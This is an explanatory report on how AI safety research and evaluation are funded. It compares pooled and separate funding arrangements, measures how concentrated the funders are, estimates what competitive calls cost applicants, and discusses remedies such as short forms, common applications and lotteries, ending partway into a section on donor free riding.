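# Pooled versus fragmented funding for AI safety research and evaluation

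## Who pays for AI safety research and what pooling means

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems under human control and stop them from doing serious harm. AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how strong its safeguards are. Foundations, governments, AI companies and individual donors pay for both. They can fund researchers through many separate channels, each with its own rules and decision-makers, or several funders can pool their channels so that researchers deal with one fund, one form or one panel. The degree of pooling affects how many people a researcher must convince that an idea is worth trying, and how badly a laboratory suffers when one donor leaves.

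Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas that give a fair picture of the technical side of the field. In some adversarial work, one team tries to make a language model obey a safety rule with very high reliability, and another looks for inputs that make it fail. Other researchers read a model's internal computations to predict what it will do, or deliberately produce a misbehaving model in the laboratory to study it. Several areas are forms of evaluation, such as "control evaluations", which test whether restrictions and monitors would still hold if AI systems worked together to get round them. Open Philanthropy warned that its list leaned towards areas its grant reviewers already knew and was not an objective ranking. A funder's reviewers therefore have some say in what counts as a fundable topic, which is one reason the number of funders matters.

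### The funders in late 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders in its 1 November edition. The amounts below are in millions of US dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How projects reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly its own search, some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No application route for AI safety |
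| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Its own search, occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Mostly its own search |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Application rounds and faster small grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Rolling applications, grouped into rounds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No open application |
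| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Calls with deadlines |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Rolling applications |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Rolling applications |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Public proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Rolling applications |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more than the other funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

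The second-largest entry, Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, is much less certain. The Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. Its AI Resilience programme, one of three priority programmes listed on its website, covers AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The estimate is based on the Foundation's June 2026 statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in such grants, with more to come. By 1 November the Foundation had still not published a list of recipients.

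Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. It finds and recommends projects, and the donors pay for them. Most of the others are small funds with a handful of staff. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has made more than 150 grants since 2023, has about one full-time employee.

The table largely leaves out governments and companies, though Manifund mentions some of their programmes in its notes. AI Forge, which the US defence research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, offers American universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, draws on philanthropists and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The chip maker NVIDIA has promised UK researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over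 five years. Manifund's totals do not include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks philanthropy has a large role to play in AI safety. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropists can build up technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate. His position may influence this view, since he runs the largest philanthropic funder in the field.

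### Four things that donors can merge

A funding stream is a body of money with its own source, rules and decision-makers. Donors who combine their streams may put their money into one account. They may accept the same application, so that a researcher writes one proposal for several donors, and have the same people review proposals for all of them. They may also let one person or panel decide where all the money goes.

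Donors can do any of these four things without the others, which allows sixteen combinations. Some would be odd in practice, because donors would find it hard to reach a joint decision if their reviewers never shared their assessments. The seven combinations below each have a real example, starting with a fund that has merged nothing.

| Fund or programme | Money | Application | Review | Final decision |
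|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR AI Safety Fund | One donor's own | Its own form | Its own | Its own |
| Longview's advice to donors | Each donor's own | None | Shared | Each donor |
| Manifund | Each donor's own | One public proposal | Separate | Each donor or regrantor |
| SFF main round, 2026 | Two donors, each with a share | One form | Shared | Each donor |
| SFF Speculation Grants | One programme budget | One form | About 40 people, separately | Each of the 40 |
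| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in one pool | None | Shared | One organisation |
| Transformative AI Fund | Many donors in one pool | One form | Shared | One team |

Astralis and the Transformative AI Fund are pooled funds, which put money from several sources under one selection process. The Transformative AI Fund is the most fully pooled, and donors of all sizes can contribute, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, a full-time team runs the fund and accepts applications at any time. SFF's main round is a coordinated platform, in which donors share an application and a review system but each decides where its own money goes. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, works similarly.

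Whether Astralis or Manifund is more pooled depends on whether one takes the donor's or the researcher's point of view. Donors to Astralis have merged their money, but researchers cannot apply for it. On Manifund, donors keep their money separate, and a researcher can show all of them a single public proposal.

SFF runs two opposite designs. In its 2026 main round, twelve part-time reviewers made recommendations for two donors, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn ($34.10 million) and Moskovitz ($29.03 million). In its Speculation Grants programme, about 40 people can each approve grants from their own budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Applicants use the same form for both, and anyone who applies for a Speculation Grant also enters the next main round.

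Regranting means giving a person or organisation a budget to make their own grants. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, passes on a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers, according to its page *Grantmaking*. It funds only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it lacks the staff to assess more. Core support also moves decisions away from the donor, because it is unrestricted money for a whole organisation rather than a named project. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received $25.6 million in core support from Coefficient in 2025, to cover three years. Block grants work similarly on a larger scale, giving an institution or government a lump sum to spend as it decides within broad limits.

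Funding streams can also stay separate until they reach the recipient. FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its commitments for 2025 came from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. It had to satisfy each of those funders, even though the combined money looks like a pool from its side.

Coefficient is hard to classify. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz always meant its research and recommendations to be shared infrastructure for any donor with similar principles. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 across all its causes. Most grants formally need approval from a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, but according to Coefficient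 Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of the grants its staff approve receive funding. Donors or their agents can refuse a grant but almost never do, so Coefficient's staff decide in practice which grants are funded.

### How concentrated the money is

The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, gives a rough measure of how far a few funders dominate. One takes each funder's share of the total, squares it and adds up the squares:

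H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Dividing one by H gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. If two funders each give half the money, H is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the equivalent number is 2. If one funder gives 90% and ten others give 1% each, H is 0.811 and the equivalent number is only 1.2, although there are eleven funders.

Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to $566.2 million. Coefficient's share is 72.2%, which contributes 0.522 to H, the sum of the squared shares. All the other funders together add 0.019, so H is 0.541, equivalent to 1.85 equal funders. The expected total for 2026 is $1,852 million, and Coefficient's share falls to 54.0%, which contributes 0.292. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012 and everyone else 0.008, so H falls to 0.330, equivalent to 3.03 equal funders.

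On these figures, the field became less concentrated while its largest funder more than doubled its giving, but the figures are uncertain. About half of the rise in the equivalent number depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, without which the number for 2026 is 2.4. Several other entries are also best guesses. Longview's $200 million, for example, comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

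Double counting has the opposite effect. Coefficient funds part of BlueDot's work, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, so the same dollar can appear in two rows. Manifund says this should not change the overall picture much. A more awkward overlap is that Moskovitz funds Coefficient and also donates to SFF and Lightcone Commons. If we move his $29 million at SFF and the roughly $5 million that Lightcone tentatively announced for its first round into Coefficient's row, the number of equal funders falls from 3.0 to 2.9.

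The $1 billion figure for Coefficient is probably not inflated by other causes, and may be low. Manifund describes it as Coefficient's allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics and make Coefficient's share of AI safety money look too large. But a Coefficient recruiting post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, puts AI grantmaking from Good Ventures alone at about $1 billion, with money from other donors on top. Coefficient's September update also counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million for the year so far.

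The 2025 entry may instead be too high. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's published grant lists, but Coefficient reports $351 million. The two figures may not cover the same work, since Coefficient's description does not mention AI governance. With the lower figure, the equivalent number for 2025 is 2.0 and the rise to 2026 is slightly smaller.

Coefficient's totals do not quite add up either. Berger put all its giving in 2026 at $2 billion, and The Next Web reported that roughly half of this goes to global health charities. Adding more than $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity takes the total past $2 billion, before any money for farm animal welfare. Multi-year commitments could explain the gap. For instance, Coefficient's $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI runs for three years. The public grant lists show only about $287 million for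 2026 so far.

The missing government money matters more than most of these corrections. If a single government spent $200 million on AI safety in 2026 (an illustrative figure), the equivalent number would rise from 3.0 to 3.6.

Manifund, which seeks donations, is also a funder in its own table. Its share is too small to affect the index, but the choice of whom to include is not entirely neutral. Manifund puts the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking organisation, under "Not included", although the institute lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025, more than Manifund's $6 million.

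The index counts each funder as an independent decision-maker, so even with perfect figures it would not reflect that some people advise several funders. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and reviews applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI.

Funding for the field could also change quickly. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger reckons that if the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would provide around $40 billion annually for all causes. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for this money, which could leave the field with far more money but no more independent funders than it has now.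 Berger said that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will receive.

### Why a large source is not a competition

Coefficient says that its staff typically identify most grantees directly and that it runs open calls only occasionally. In 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it told applicants that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals. Most of its 54% is therefore not awarded through competitive calls, in which a funder openly invites proposals by a deadline and ranks them against one another.

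Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on its 2025 call for technical research, about 11% of the $351 million it committed that year. This is only a rough guide to the share of its funding awarded through open calls, because it had more money available for good proposals and was running other calls at the same time. Staff assessed applications as they arrived instead of ranking them all after the deadline, so even this call was not a strict contest.

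Since then, Coefficient has moved further towards seeking out projects itself. In January 2026 it closed its open call on AI governance so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* page. According to the recruiting post from May, staff decide that an organisation ought to exist, look for a founder, and then help that person start it. Coefficient's post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* calls this "active" grantmaking, as opposed to "passive" grantmaking, which handles renewals and incoming applications. Active grantmaking can be far from a competition. Coefficient recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

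Researchers can still apply to Coefficient, which has open calls for training programmes and events. In September 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind, which invites proposals for new AI safety organisations and has no deadline. But the funders that Manifund marks as taking general applications account for only $142 million of the expected 2026 total, or about 8%. The share open to applicants is higher than that, because Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences also run calls on particular topics. Even so, a researcher without contacts can compete for much less money than the full total.

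Coefficient says it doesn't give more because it is short of staff. In its May post, it claimed that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has worked as a temporary reviewer for SFF doubted this. SFF hires people for a month or two, the commenter wrote, and they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same.

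Coefficient replied that a group may have a funding gap because it wants money from someone else, because its extra spending would be useful but not useful enough to clear Coefficient's bar, or because it is waiting for a busy investigator. Starting new organisations also takes far more staff time than answering applications. This seems plausible, though Coefficient was writing to recruit staff and so had an obvious reason to stress the shortage. It has since sped up, partly by cutting approval steps, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. In September it still named staff time as its main constraint. If that is right, adding money to Coefficient's pool adds little grantmaking until Coefficient hires more people, whereas a donor who sets up a separate fund with its own reviewers also adds some capacity to evaluate grants.

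## How a single competitive call works and what it costs applicants

Coefficient's staff spend their own time looking for projects. A competitive call shifts much of that work onto applicants. The funder pays its reviewers, but nobody adds up the hours that rejected applicants spend applying. Those hours matter for pooling because one large call can replace several application forms with one, but it can also attract hundreds of applicants, most of whom will be rejected.

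The UK AI Security Institute has published enough about its Alignment Project to allow a rough estimate. The Institute is a research body within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The project funds research on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and stay under human control.

### The Alignment Project step by step

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen organisations that back the project, including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, foundations, and technology companies. The project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new backers had brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and is the only backer for which that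 announcement gives a figure.

Researchers fill in one form on the department's website, but the funders have merged less than the single total suggests. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Only some of them consider for-profit companies, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The government's grant terms are fixed, but the institute's *How to apply* says other funders may set their own. The project is therefore part pooled fund and part coordinated platform.

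Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. The form allowed 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Researchers at the Institute, known as Research Sponsors, judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and it had to pass on all five. The timetable allowed about a week for this review. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback.

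Shortlisted teams then spent three to four weeks working with a Research Sponsor on a full proposal and a detailed budget. The Sponsor took no part in the final assessment, because the Institute did not want people judging projects they had helped to shape. An independent panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board decided which to fund. Winners receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, so they normally need enough cash to cover their work until the first payment.

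The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It rejected about seven in eight at the first stage, based on 1,200 words and a list of earlier work. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average would be £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the full £27 million.

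One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Institute had told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

In February 2026 the Institute promised a second round that summer, and its page *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August the Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It had invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals and try again, but about 740 of them now have no second round to enter, which makes their work on the first less useful than it seemed at the time.

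OpenAI contributed after applications had closed and experts had reviewed them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the money "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", and describes the grant as a way to fund more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing fits this account, but the project's rules would have allowed OpenAI to score proposals itself, so outsiders have to take its word that it had not influenced the selection.

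Late money of this kind helps applicants because they don't have to write new applications. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the additional £12 million paid for another 27. A donor who had spent that £12 million on a separate call would have asked many of the same people to apply twice.

### Why effort can use up the value of the awards

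Economists use contest theory to study competitions in which every entrant spends time or money but only some win. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom applied it to research grants in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (*PLOS Biology*, 2019). In their model, each researcher has an idea of some scientific value and chooses how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time. A good idea is easier to write up convincingly than a poor one, so the funder can learn something about the ranking of ideas from the ranking of proposals. But the proposals have no value to the funder beyond this, and writing them takes time that researchers could have spent on research.

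A stripped-down version shows why this gets worse as the funded share falls. Suppose that a funder supports a fraction p of researchers, that reviewers rank proposals perfectly, and that a proposal of a given strength takes everyone the same effort. Suppose also that the ideas have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that effort is measured in the same units. The idea right at the cutoff is then worth 1 − p. If winning took less effort than that, a researcher just below the cutoff would gain by working a little harder and overtaking someone. Competition therefore pushes each winner's effort up to about 1 − p. The average winning idea is worth 1 − p/2, so the share of its value that goes into the contest is:

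(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)

If the funder supports half of the researchers, applicants' effort uses up 67% of the value. If it supports one in five, the figure is 89%, and at the Alignment Project's rate of 7.5% it is 96%. When few people win, the best losing ideas are almost as good as the winning ones, so the winners have to put in effort worth nearly as much as they stand to gain to stay ahead.

Gross and Bergstrom's own model is more realistic because reviewers make mistakes and researchers with better ideas have an advantage in writing proposals. They still found that the effort lost on proposals can be comparable to the scientific value of all the research funded, especially when there are few awards. Researchers who also want grants for promotion or prestige put more work into proposals than the science alone would justify, and a programme with few awards can then hold science back overall.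 In the simple version, this happens once the extra rewards are worth more than p/2. With one in five proposals funded, that is only 0.1, or about a ninth of the value of the average winning idea.

These results depend heavily on how much the best ideas differ in value. If instead a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, so that the share worth more than v is 1/v², the average winning idea is worth twice as much as the one at the cutoff, however few ideas the funder supports. Effort then always uses up half of the value. So if a handful of safety projects matter much more than the others, wasted effort is less of a concern, and it becomes more important that reviewers can find those projects.

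### What applications cost in practice

Measured effort is lower than the simple model suggests, but still large. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. A new proposal took 38 working days on average and a resubmitted one took 28. They estimated that researchers had spent 550 working years on the 3,727 proposals in one round, about a fifth of which succeeded.

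*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists who sought federal grants in the United States. The average proposal took 171 hours: 116 from the lead researcher and 55 from colleagues. The paper estimated that success rates below about 20% would eventually drive at least half of active researchers away from federal funding. The Alignment Project's success rate is well below that, although a single call with a short form wears applicants down less than a career of applications would.

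Neither survey found that people who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to win. This is hard to reconcile with the contest model, in which more effort improves an applicant's rank. One explanation is that researchers with weaker ideas work longer to make up for them, which would hide the benefit. Another is that most serious applicants already put in about the same effort, so the remaining differences are mostly noise. Researchers may also be spending more time than is useful, in which case a funder could shorten its forms and lose little information.

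This example for the Alignment Project assumes that each application takes 80 hours, a working year has 1,720 hours, and employing a researcher for a year costs £100,000. The 800 applications would then take 64,000 hours, or about 37 person-years. The £27 million would pay for 270 person-years of research, so the time spent applying would equal about 14% of the research time funded. The table shows how this percentage changes with the hours spent on each application.

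| Assumed time per application | Person-years for 800 applicants | Share of the 270 funded |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 37 | 14% |
| 171 hours, the American average | 80 | 29% |
| 38 working days, the Australian average for new proposals | 138 | 51% |
| 40 hours, plus 80 more if shortlisted | 23 | 9% |
| 16 hours, plus 80 more if shortlisted | 12 | 4% |

The last two rows are closer to what the Institute asked for, because only 101 teams had to write a full proposal. The hours are still guesses, since the Institute has not published a survey of its applicants. Applying would use as much research time as the fund provides if each of the 800 applications took about 580 hours.

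The £12 million that extra backers added after people had applied lowered this ratio from 25% to 14%, with no more work for applicants. The £15 million originally announced would have paid for only 150 person-years, compared with the 37 person-years spent on applications.

Some of the time spent applying is useful, because writing a proposal can sharpen a plan and shortlisted teams had weeks of advice from a specialist. But the researchers in the American survey reported only modest benefits of this kind, and most Alignment Project applicants never reached the stage where advice was available.

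### Small grants and separate forms

A competitive call looks much worse for applicants when the grants are small. The website grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, ran a $1 million round in the summer of 2026 for projects that aim to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, provided the money. According to Manifund, 33 of the 581 applications received grants, a success rate of 5.7%, and the average grant was $30,303. Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, nearly three times as many as they could fund.

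At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, a person-year costing £100,000 comes to about $134,000, so $1 million buys 7.5 person-years. If each application had taken 80 hours, applicants would have spent 27 person-years applying. They surely spent much less, as few people would give two weeks to a one-in-eighteen chance of $30,000. But if applications took more than 22 hours on average, the round used up more working time than it paid for. Many people in the field earn less than this calculation assumes, and if a year of work costs half as much, the break-even point doubles to 44 hours.

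Metascientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that pays one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they lose 300 working days, more than the winner will work in the year. A recent AI safety round came close to these conditions. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. On the same assumptions, the applicants' time would have been worth as much as the grants if each had spent about 17 hours applying.

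Much longer applications can be reasonable for large grants. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of projects that researchers propose themselves, expects to fund about one in 20 applicants to its latest round for early-career scientists. If each proposal takes 171 hours, applicants together spend about two person-years writing for every award. That much work is easier to justify for an ERC award, which can be worth €1.5 million over five years, than for a $30,000 grant.

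Applicants spend more time when separate funders each require their own form. Suppose that grantmaking.ai's 581 applicants each spent eight hours on their application, and that three funders had each awarded part of the same $1 million. The second row below assumes that applicants can reuse most of their text, so each additional form takes three hours.

| Arrangement | Hours per applicant | Total person-years | Share of the 7.5 funded |
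|---|---|---|---|
| One form for all the money | 8 | 2.7 | 36% |
| Three forms, text mostly reusable | 14 | 4.7 | 63% |
| Three forms, nothing reusable | 24 | 8.1 | 109% |

If the three funders contributed $1 million each, all the percentages would fall by two-thirds. The ranking would stay the same, and a common form would still save 2 to 5.4 person-years. A shared first screening could also save the funders time, since it would require 581 readings instead of the 1,743 required if three teams each read every application. But it would remove two chances for someone to spot a project that the first reader missed.

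Contest theory suggests that these savings are limited. A common form removes duplicated paperwork, such as three budgets in three formats, but it doesn't change the number of awards or applicants. Applicants competing for 33 grants through one form have about as much reason to outdo each other as they had when three funders gave 11 grants each. They may therefore spend some of the time they save polishing that form.

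### Shorter forms, common forms and lotteries

A short first stage is the best supported of the remedies, at least in theory. In the Alignment Project example, it cuts applicants' time from 37 person-years to between 12 and 23. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Institute had used the same two-stage design for its smaller Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Other AI safety funders have shortened the whole application. The GTR AI Safety Fund asks for one to three pages and a CV. BlueDot Impact's form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and its forms for larger grants take about 45.

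BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, an average of about $7,200. At $134,000 a year, that pays for 92 hours of work. Even if every application took 45 minutes, BlueDot would have to receive more than 120 applications per grant before applicants spent as much time applying as the grants paid for. The risk with very short forms is that they give reviewers less information and make it easy to apply on the off chance, so the funder's staff have more applications to read.

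Funders can also pay applicants to write the long proposal. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which funds research on uses of AI with support from the US National Science Foundation, received 125 proposals. According to Bak-Coleman, it gave eight teams $250,000 each to develop their projects for six months and then compete for $10 million. He objects to other parts of the design, especially that members of the selection committee could win. But paying finalists moves the cost of the second stage from the applicants to the funder, who can then see how large it is.

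AI safety already has a loose form of common application. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. Someone who lost in grantmaking.ai's round can therefore reach other donors without writing a new application. Donors normally pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to its reviewers. Large donors get discounts.

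The full fee on the $45 million that it expects to distribute in its first round would be $2.25 million, or about 17 person-years of work. If a common form saves each applicant six hours, as in the middle row of the table above, about 4,800 applicants would have to use it to save that much time. Shorter paperwork alone can hardly justify the fee, so most of the benefit has to come from donors sharing reviewers. In the same example, the common form would stop saving time if the easier application attracted 75% more applicants.

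Partial lotteries reduce competition between applicants. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and then draw the winners at random from the rest. Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed this for American science in *Research Funding: the Case for a Modified Lottery*, and Gross and Bergstrom recommend it as one way to reduce wasted effort. An applicant only has to meet the reviewers' standard, so there is no reason to keep polishing a proposal beyond that point.

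In the simple contest model, suppose a funder can support one researcher in ten and the value of ideas is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under strict ranking, the average winning idea is worth 0.95 and effort uses up 0.90 of that, which leaves 0.05. Now suppose the funder holds a lottery among the better half of the ideas instead. Each has a one-in-five chance, so a researcher whose idea only just qualifies is willing to put in effort worth only 0.1. Five people qualify for each award, and their effort adds up to 0.5. The average winning idea is worth less, at 0.75, but 0.25 is left after subtracting effort.

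The lottery does worse than strict ranking under the other distribution, in which a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Strict ranking leaves 3.2 per award and the lottery leaves 1.4, because a random draw misses too many of the exceptional ideas. A funder that runs a lottery is in effect assuming that the proposals above the bar are similar in value, or that its reviewers cannot tell which are better.

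New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery of this kind for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants and found that 63% approved of the lottery for these grants, but only 40% would accept one for other types. Most also said the lottery had made no difference to the time they spent on their application. This is evidence against the main benefit Gross and Bergstrom hoped for, although the answers were self-reported and applicants still had a minimum standard to meet.

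In AI safety, a draw would fit most naturally among proposals that reviewers already like. The grantmaking.ai round could have drawn its 33 winners from the 91 endorsed projects. The Alignment Project could have drawn 60 from its 101 shortlisted teams, which would have saved nearly five person-years of work on full proposals if each takes 80 hours. But the Institute's specialists helped improve the projects at the full-proposal stage, and teams would have lost that help under a draw.

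Caps on applications are the bluntest remedy. The Alignment Project let institutions and individuals submit as many distinct proposals as they liked. A limit of one per institution would have cut the number of proposals from over 800 to at most 466 and raised the success rate to about 13%. Large universities would then have had to run internal contests to choose their proposal, which would have used up some of the hours saved.

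Limits on reapplying are unpopular as well. In April 2026 the ERC announced that it would make unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. It withdrew most of the plan within two weeks, after more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. The signatories argued that the plan would punish good proposals and fall hardest on younger researchers and those at poorer institutions.

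A funder can also avoid much of the work that goes into failed applications by funding a larger share of the people it invites to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who included applications rejected without a full review in the total. That is fewer than three applications per grant, compared with more than 13 for the Alignment Project and nearly 18 for grantmaking.ai. To reach such a rate, a funder needs either more money or a narrower call, and a narrower call excludes some of the newcomers an open competition is meant to find.

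### What machine-written proposals have changed

All these calculations treat the number of applicants as given, but since 2025 it has been rising fast in some of the largest competitions. The ERC received 7,710 applications for its early-career Starting Grants in October 2026, up 60% in a year. It had money for about 373 awards, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. In the previous round, about 4,800 people applied and 421 won. More applications and a smaller budget have cut the success rate from roughly 9% to 5%.

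Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu who has served on an ERC panel, blames artificial intelligence for much of the increase. She told ERR News that she had reviewed far more proposals than before that seemed largely machine-written, and that average quality had not risen with the number of applications. She inferred AI use from how dull and unoriginal the text was, which is weak evidence because people also write dull proposals without AI. She also thinks a good idea in a well-written application has about the same chance as ever.

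A change in eligibility is a simpler explanation for at least part of the jump. The ERC used to accept people between two and seven years after their doctorate, but for this round it accepted anyone up to ten years after. That doubled the window, which could account for a 60% rise without any contribution from AI.

The wider window does not easily explain other figures. Starting Grant applications had already grown by 22% and 13% in the two previous rounds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers and did not get the wider window, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. Digi24's *Sistemul de reclamații al UE, sub presiunea inteligenței artificiale* reported that a European Commission spokesman attributed the general growth in EU research proposals partly to AI writing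 tools, but said cuts in national budgets might also play a role. AI tools have probably contributed, but none of these figures isolates their effect.

Whatever the cause of the increase, ERC panels that once discussed 50 to 150 proposals in a week now face more than 250, according to Times Higher Education. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, began introducing eight changes in October 2026 in response to high application volumes and generative AI. UKRI will work with universities to limit applications to some calls, test letting its own staff reject proposals before expert review, and interview candidates for riskier awards. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals.

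This last change saves the funder time partly by giving applicants more work. If the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had each reviewed eight expressions of interest, at an hour each, they would have spent another 3.7 person-years on the call.

According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions to Project Tailwind that appear AI-generated. Such a filter takes little effort to run, but it can exclude founders with good ideas who used a chatbot to tidy their English, and it will catch fewer AI-generated submissions as chatbots improve.

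In Gross and Bergstrom's model, making proposals easier to write does more harm than the extra volume of applications alone would. A contest between proposals tests ideas only because good ideas are easier to write up well. If a chatbot can make a poor idea look just as convincing, reviewers learn less from each page. Short first stages are especially vulnerable, because applicants can now produce 1,200 fluent words in minutes. Funders that want to keep their forms short will have to rely more on evidence a chatbot cannot easily supply, such as past work or an interview, and newcomers have less past work to show.

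## How donors share the cost of the same projects

Donors who use a common application form can see the same projects, but they still have to decide who pays. Two donors may each be willing to fund a whole project if necessary, but each would prefer that the other pay so it can spend its own money on causes only it cares about. Economists use the term "free riding" for when a donor withholds money from a project it values because another donor is likely to pay.

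According to the Lightcone Commons website, donors want to be the last to fund a project, whereas investors in a promising company want to be first because early money buys the largest stake.

### What the standard model predicts

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out the standard model in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Each person divides a budget between private spending and gifts to a public good, which benefits everyone. People take each other's gifts as given and add money until they would rather spend the next dollar privately. For donors, "private spending" can stand for projects that no other donor values. Each person ignores the benefit of their gifts to the others, so they give less in total than they would all prefer.

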